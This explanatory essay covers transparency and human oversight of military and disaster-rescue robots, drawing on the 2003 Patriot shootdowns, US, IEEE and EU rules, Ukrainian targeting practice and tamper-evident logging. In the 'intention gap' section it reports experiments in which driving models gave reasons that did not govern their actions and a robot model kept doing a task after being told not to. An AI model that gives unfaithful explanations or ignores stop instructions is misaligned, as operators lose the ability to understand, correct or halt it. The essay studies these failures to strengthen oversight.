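Two robots of the same design may behave differently. The civilian version might stop whenever a person comes within 2 metres, while the army might have shortened that distance on its version. A firefighter who trained with the civilian version could step in front of the military one and expect it to stop. Visible markings would help people tell the versions apart, but each buyer also has to test its own version.

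Sellers and military buyers can disagree about who controls the product. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while the defence secretary insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it for any purpose it considered lawful. The defence secretary then sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to guard against foreign sabotage of national security systems, and Anthropic sued. Robots could cause similar disputes. An army might reject a robot because its manufacturer can stop it remotely, even though a fire service might want that feature.

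Civilians near a military robot generally can't give it orders, and they may not share a language with the soldiers who can. They need to know how far away to stay, which side it will pass on and how to reach a person in charge. The law of war requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An operator who learns this from a civilian's shout or a camera image must therefore stop the weapon.

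The person coordinating a rescue in a disaster area may not have the authority to command every robot there. The United Nations' Oslo Guidelines, which cover foreign military help after disasters, leave military equipment under military control but put the relief operation as a whole under civilian authority. The coordinator could ask the army to keep B out of the west wing, but only the army could give the command. The teams can save time by agreeing beforehand that if either operator calls "stop B", they will stop it first and discuss it afterwards.

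### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its software classifies each track, and a crew either approves launches or lets the software fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) system sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide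 and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

The board found several causes. Engineers had based the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile on weapons from around the world rather than on those Iraq had, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's IFF had probably failed. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode, and its communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not see the wider air traffic. The crew's training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, and had included little practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

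On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) adds that a commander ordered the launchers to be ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched once the launchers were ready.

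Better explanations could have addressed some of these failures:

| Failure | What a better explanation could have done |
|---|---|
| Broad criteria for a missile | Shown that the track also fitted an aircraft coming in to land |
| No IFF reply | Reminded the crew that a friendly aircraft with a fault doesn't reply either, but not detected the fault |
| Missing communications equipment | Nothing, since the battery didn't have the information |
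| Training to trust the system and fire early | Little, without different training |
| Automatic mode | Warned that readying the launchers would fire the missiles |

The last failure was the easiest to explain, because a single line of text could have shown the commander what the order would do. For the Tornado, the screen might have read "Missile or landing aircraft, no IFF reply". The crew could have read that in a few seconds, but would still have had to choose between the risk of killing allies and the risk of being hit by a missile. The engineers would also have needed to program the software to consider landing aircraft as an alternative.

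The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also noted that real attacks were rare, with nine ballistic-missile attacks compared with about 41,000 friendly flights. If the software had recognised all nine missiles but mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have displayed about four false missile symbols, nearly a third of the total. Stricter criteria or a working IFF system could have lowered this proportion, but a clear explanation beside each symbol would not have.

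### The rules in December 2026

Three sets of rules address some of these problems, but they cover different robots:

| | US Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 text) | IEEE 7001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding within the US Department of Defense | Voluntary | Law |
| Coverage | Weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions | Any autonomous system | Civilian AI, with most duties for high-risk systems |
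| Operators | Clear interface, feedback on status, procedures for switching functions on and off | Transparency levels 0 to 5 | Instructions, trained supervisors, a way to stop the system |
| Bystanders | Design must account for risks to non-targets | Transparency levels 0 to 5 | Notice that they are interacting with AI, unless obvious |
| Investigators | Auditable technologies and data sources | Transparency levels 0 to 5 | Automatic logs, normally kept for at least six months |
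| Status | Deadline for a replacement passed on 3 September 2026 | In use since 2022 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone doesn't have to approve every shot, since the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

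The interface has to be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by making clear which actions they need to take and which the system will take. The commander in Scharre's account of the F/A-18 shootdown lacked this information. The interface also has to give feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

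Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks don't need this review if their targets are objects, such as missiles, rather than people. A Patriot-like system could qualify for the exemption, though the interface rules would still apply. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

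This 2023 text may already be out of date. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. Senator Gallego (2026) had warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a rushed revision could put US troops and allies at risk if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. A commander would have to check whether a new version has replaced the 2023 provisions before relying on them.

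WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo rather than from Directive 3000.09. But the division that helps to teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

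In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7001, the finished version of the draft transparency standard that Winfield and colleagues describe. It sets levels of transparency for each of five groups, including users, bystanders and investigators, and an assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has the property each level requires. Buyers can also specify levels before anyone builds the robot. An army and a fire service buying B together could demand a high level for investigators and a separate level for bystanders.

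The draft makes transparency measurable in that two assessors should be able to agree on whether a feature exists, but it doesn't measure whether the feature helps people make decisions. It also has no separate group for commanders, who may authorise a mission without seeing the robot's screen.

The EU AI Act sets the most specific duties on logs and supervision. High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, and their instructions must describe their accuracy, limitations and known risks. The organisation using the system must assign people with the necessary training and authority to supervise it. These supervisors must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely.

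None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Whether a search robot counts as high-risk depends on its use and the product laws that apply to it.

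The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it can apply when an army lends its robot to a civilian rescue service. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, so neither the Act nor the directive covers an unarmed search robot while the army uses it. Other safety and military rules may still apply, but neither of these two requires the robot to be understandable to a survivor in its path.

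International talks have not filled the gap. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. As of March 2026, they had still not agreed on a definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement to the convention's expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft text, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. A new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states accept it, so none could have been in force in December, whatever the conference decided, and the existing law of war still applies.

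### Ukraine and approval without time to judge

Rules that require human judgment achieve little if people have no time to exercise it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, discusses this problem in Ukraine. A platform called Avengers analyses drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It doesn't fire weapons, and people check the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. But the article raises the possibility that exhausted analysts might approve recommendations they can't properly assess.

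The figure of 12,000 identifications a week isn't enough to determine whether approval is meaningful. It amounts to one every 50 seconds, day and night. Spending two minutes on each would take 400 hours a week, or ten people working 40 hours each. Five people would have one minute for each. Many identifications may never lead to a strike, and some targets are easier to check than others. Investigators would also need the number of reviewers, the time they spent on each target and the evidence on their screens.

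Staff shortages make the worry more plausible. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian frontline units have 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Cheap drones and automatic target identification have also cut the time between spotting and attacking a target from days to minutes.

In *Хто відповідає, коли автономний дрон помиляється?* ("Who is responsible when an autonomous drone makes a mistake?"), Bar Zohar argues that formal approval means little if the operator lacks the time, information or opportunity to make a reasoned decision. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) similarly argue that oversight of military AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran satisfies the requirement for a human decision in name only.

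A military could test human review of targets in exercises by including some targets it knows to be wrong. Suppose reviewers approve 99% of the right targets and 98% of the wrong ones. Their sensitivity, d′, is then only about 0.27, so their review adds almost nothing to the software's judgment, even though a person approves every strike.

However, people don't always defer to military AI. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a targeting system. They tended to be averse to its advice, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion, which helps only when the advice is right. An experiment may not reproduce the fatigue and workload that analysts face in a war.

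For some weapons, approving each shot may be impractical. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can detect and destroy incoming drones without approval for each one. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a massed attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors fire under rules people set in advance. The important human decisions would then be where the interceptors may fly, what they may attack and when to switch them off.

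US plans are moving in a similar direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions.

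### The "intention gap"

Even an operator with plenty of time might not know what she is approving. The News International's *AI warfare* attributes this argument, called the "intention gap", to unnamed experts. It comes from the cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz, who published *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War Is an Illusion* (2026) in MIT Technology Review in April. The argument has four steps:

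1. An AI system interprets an instruction rather than simply carrying it out.
2. People can't reliably see how it has interpreted the instruction.
3. They may therefore approve an action without foreseeing what it involves.
4. Their approval then gives them less control than it appears to.

For example, the operator tells B to clear a route to the storeroom. B plans to push aside a beam that supports the ceiling of the next room, but her screen shows only "Clearing route". If she approves, she does so without knowing the action's most important consequence. Maoz recommends more research into what happens inside AI systems, including research that uses methods from the study of human intentions.

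An operator who approves a robot's action because of the reason it writes could be approving something other than what that reason describes. In experiments, some driving models wrote reasons that didn't affect their driving, and the vision-language-action (VLA) model π0.5 almost always carried out a task even when researchers told it not to.

But many accidents don't involve a hidden plan. The Tempe software lost a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her, and Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles. Both errors came from rules that engineers had written and could read, so inspecting a neural network for its intentions would not have revealed them. The people supervising the systems didn't know enough about those rules.

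*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection using a US strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. A preliminary military investigation blamed outdated intelligence. The reply argues that the system had no intentions and that checking the age of its data would probably have flagged the error. It assumes AI helped select the school, but the evidence it cites shows only that the military used AI to process intelligence during the campaign. Minab is therefore a better example of the danger of old data than of a failure of AI.

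The disagreement is partly about words. Maoz's argument doesn't depend on robots having intentions in a psychological sense, since B's plan for the beam would be just as dangerous if it were only a calculation. It is more useful to ask whether a person who sees the robot's display can predict what will happen if they approve. Researchers could test this by asking people for predictions and comparing them with the results.

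### Tested limits as an alternative

The LessWrong reply argues that commanders need to know a weapon's error rates and known failures more than they need an explanation of its reasoning. A naval officer can be responsible for firing a cruise missile without understanding its guidance algorithm, provided she knows what it can do, how it fails and which rules apply. The reply proposes dividing a targeting system into parts, such as one that estimates civilian harm and another that checks how old the data is, and testing each against the existing human process.

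War on the Rocks, a national security site, argues that human control is sometimes impossible and that human involvement can make a system perform worse. Patriot crews had authority over their systems and still shot down friendly aircraft. Giving crews another approval button would have done little to fix the system's broad criteria for identifying threats or the lack of communications equipment.

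Operating limits can protect people even when nobody understands the policy. Suppose separate software keeps B below 0.5 metres per second and stops it from pushing anything. If the operator decides to stop B, the command takes one second to arrive and B takes two more to halt, so B travels at most 1.5 metres. The ban on pushing would also protect the ceiling, even if B's reasoning didn't mention the beam. But it would stop B from freeing a survivor trapped behind a light door, so somebody would need authority to lift the ban.

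Testing very rare failures is difficult. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure. They would need about 3,000 such trials to show that fewer than one friendly flight in 1,000 would look like a missile, and about 123,000 to show that fewer than one in 41,000 would, where 41,000 is the number of flights in the 2003 campaign. Simulations can supply many trials, but they may leave out whatever causes the failure in the field.

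The tests also have to resemble the actual conditions. Patriot's criteria covered missiles from all over the world but did not suit a landing route in Kuwait. An opponent can change tactics after the tests, and a software update can make old results unreliable. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires tests against opponents who adapt and monitoring for changes that call for new tests.

A stop control has a different weakness, which is that somebody has to know when to use it. The crew that fired on the Tornado could have held their fire, but the information on their screen gave them a reason to shoot. An operator can press stop without a full account of B's reasoning, but she needs to know its position and next action, and she needs a warning when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was tested in. This explanation is shorter than most explanations that researchers have studied and easier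 to check against what the robot does.

### Readable to whom?

Making a robot readable can also help an opponent. In the doorway example, B's curved path would reveal its destination as clearly to an opponent standing next to the survivor as to the survivor herself. An open radio message such as "West blocked, B turning back" would reveal both the blockage and B's route.

Encryption lets authorised people read a robot's messages while hiding the content from outsiders, but an opponent may still be able to detect the transmission and trace it to its source. A robot close to an opponent may therefore have to transmit less or delay transmitting, even if that leaves its operator with less current information.

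Latent vectors and emergent signals are poor substitutes for encryption, because an opponent who captures a robot may also capture the network that produces or interprets them. The team's own operator also can't read the messages without a probe or a translation, so encrypted plain language is a better choice if the operator has to supervise the exchange.

Movement can't be encrypted, but it doesn't have to reveal everything. In the hallway experiments by Goyal and colleagues, people responded well when a robot signalled on which side it would pass, without needing to know its destination. A military robot among civilians could signal its passing side and keep its destination secret. More generally, each group could receive a different part of the information:

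| Person | What they need | How they could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or commander | Destination, next action, uncertainty, limits | Encrypted link |
| Partner team | Areas to avoid, timing, how to request a stop | Shared channel with restricted content |
| Bystander | Passing side, safe distance, whether it will stop | Movement, lights, signs or speech |
| Investigator | The full record, including human decisions | Protected log, after the event |

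Secrecy can't justify withholding all information from bystanders, because a survivor has no password to access it and only a second or two to react. In combat, though, a light or spoken warning could draw fire towards the robot and the people near it. The commander has to weigh that danger before sending a robot among civilians, since the robot may be unable to judge it on the spot.

Publishing test results raises a similar problem. Under the proposal in the LessWrong reply, militaries would publish error rates and known failures, which would help the public judge whether a system is fit for use. But a detailed list of the conditions in which software misidentifies vehicles could help an opponent disguise them. Independent inspectors with security clearance could see the full results, while the public sees overall error rates and which uses the military has ruled out. Without some outside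 access, secrecy adds to the opacity of the AI itself. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box" (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*).

### Protected logs and later investigation

An investigator doesn't need information in real time, so much of what a military withholds during a mission can go into a log, similar to the ethical black box for civilian robots. According to Bar Zohar, the record should show, after an autonomous weapon causes harm, what the last meaningful human decision was, what the weapon was allowed to do, what it actually did, and whether its actions complied with the mission, the rules for using force and the law.

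To answer the first question, the log needs to include what the operator's screen showed as well as the robot's data. If a crew had approved a strike on a track labelled "missile", investigators would need to know whether the screen also showed that the track might be an aircraft, and how much time passed between the label and the approval. If the log recorded only "operator approved", investigators could blame someone who had four seconds to decide and saw one misleading symbol.

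Encryption can stop unauthorised people from reading the log, but it doesn't prove that nobody has altered it. Engineers can make changes detectable by giving each entry a hash, a short code that software calculates from its contents and the previous hash:

hash₂ = H(entry₂, hash₁)

If someone later changes entry 1, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the robot should regularly send its latest hash to an independent body. The hash doesn't reveal what is in the log. This method detects changes made after recording, but it can't show that the original entries were true or that the robot recorded everything that mattered.

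A robot may also be destroyed or captured. Erasing its log would keep secrets from an opponent but could destroy the only evidence of a mistake. Sending encrypted copies to the control station during the mission preserves more of the evidence, but uses bandwidth and requires more radio transmissions. If the link is too weak for video, the robot could at least send its commands, changes of classification, human approvals and stop requests, which take up little space.

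The army that used the robot should not be the only one able to open its log. One option is to split the decryption key between the military and an independent investigator, so that neither can read the log alone. The military could then block an inquiry by withholding its part of the key, so the law would have to define when the military must hand it over. Where civilian and military teams share a disaster area, they need to agree on log access and a common clock before the mission. If robot A's clock runs ten seconds behind robot B's, A's warning will be logged ten seconds too early, which could suggest that B ignored a warning it had not yet received.
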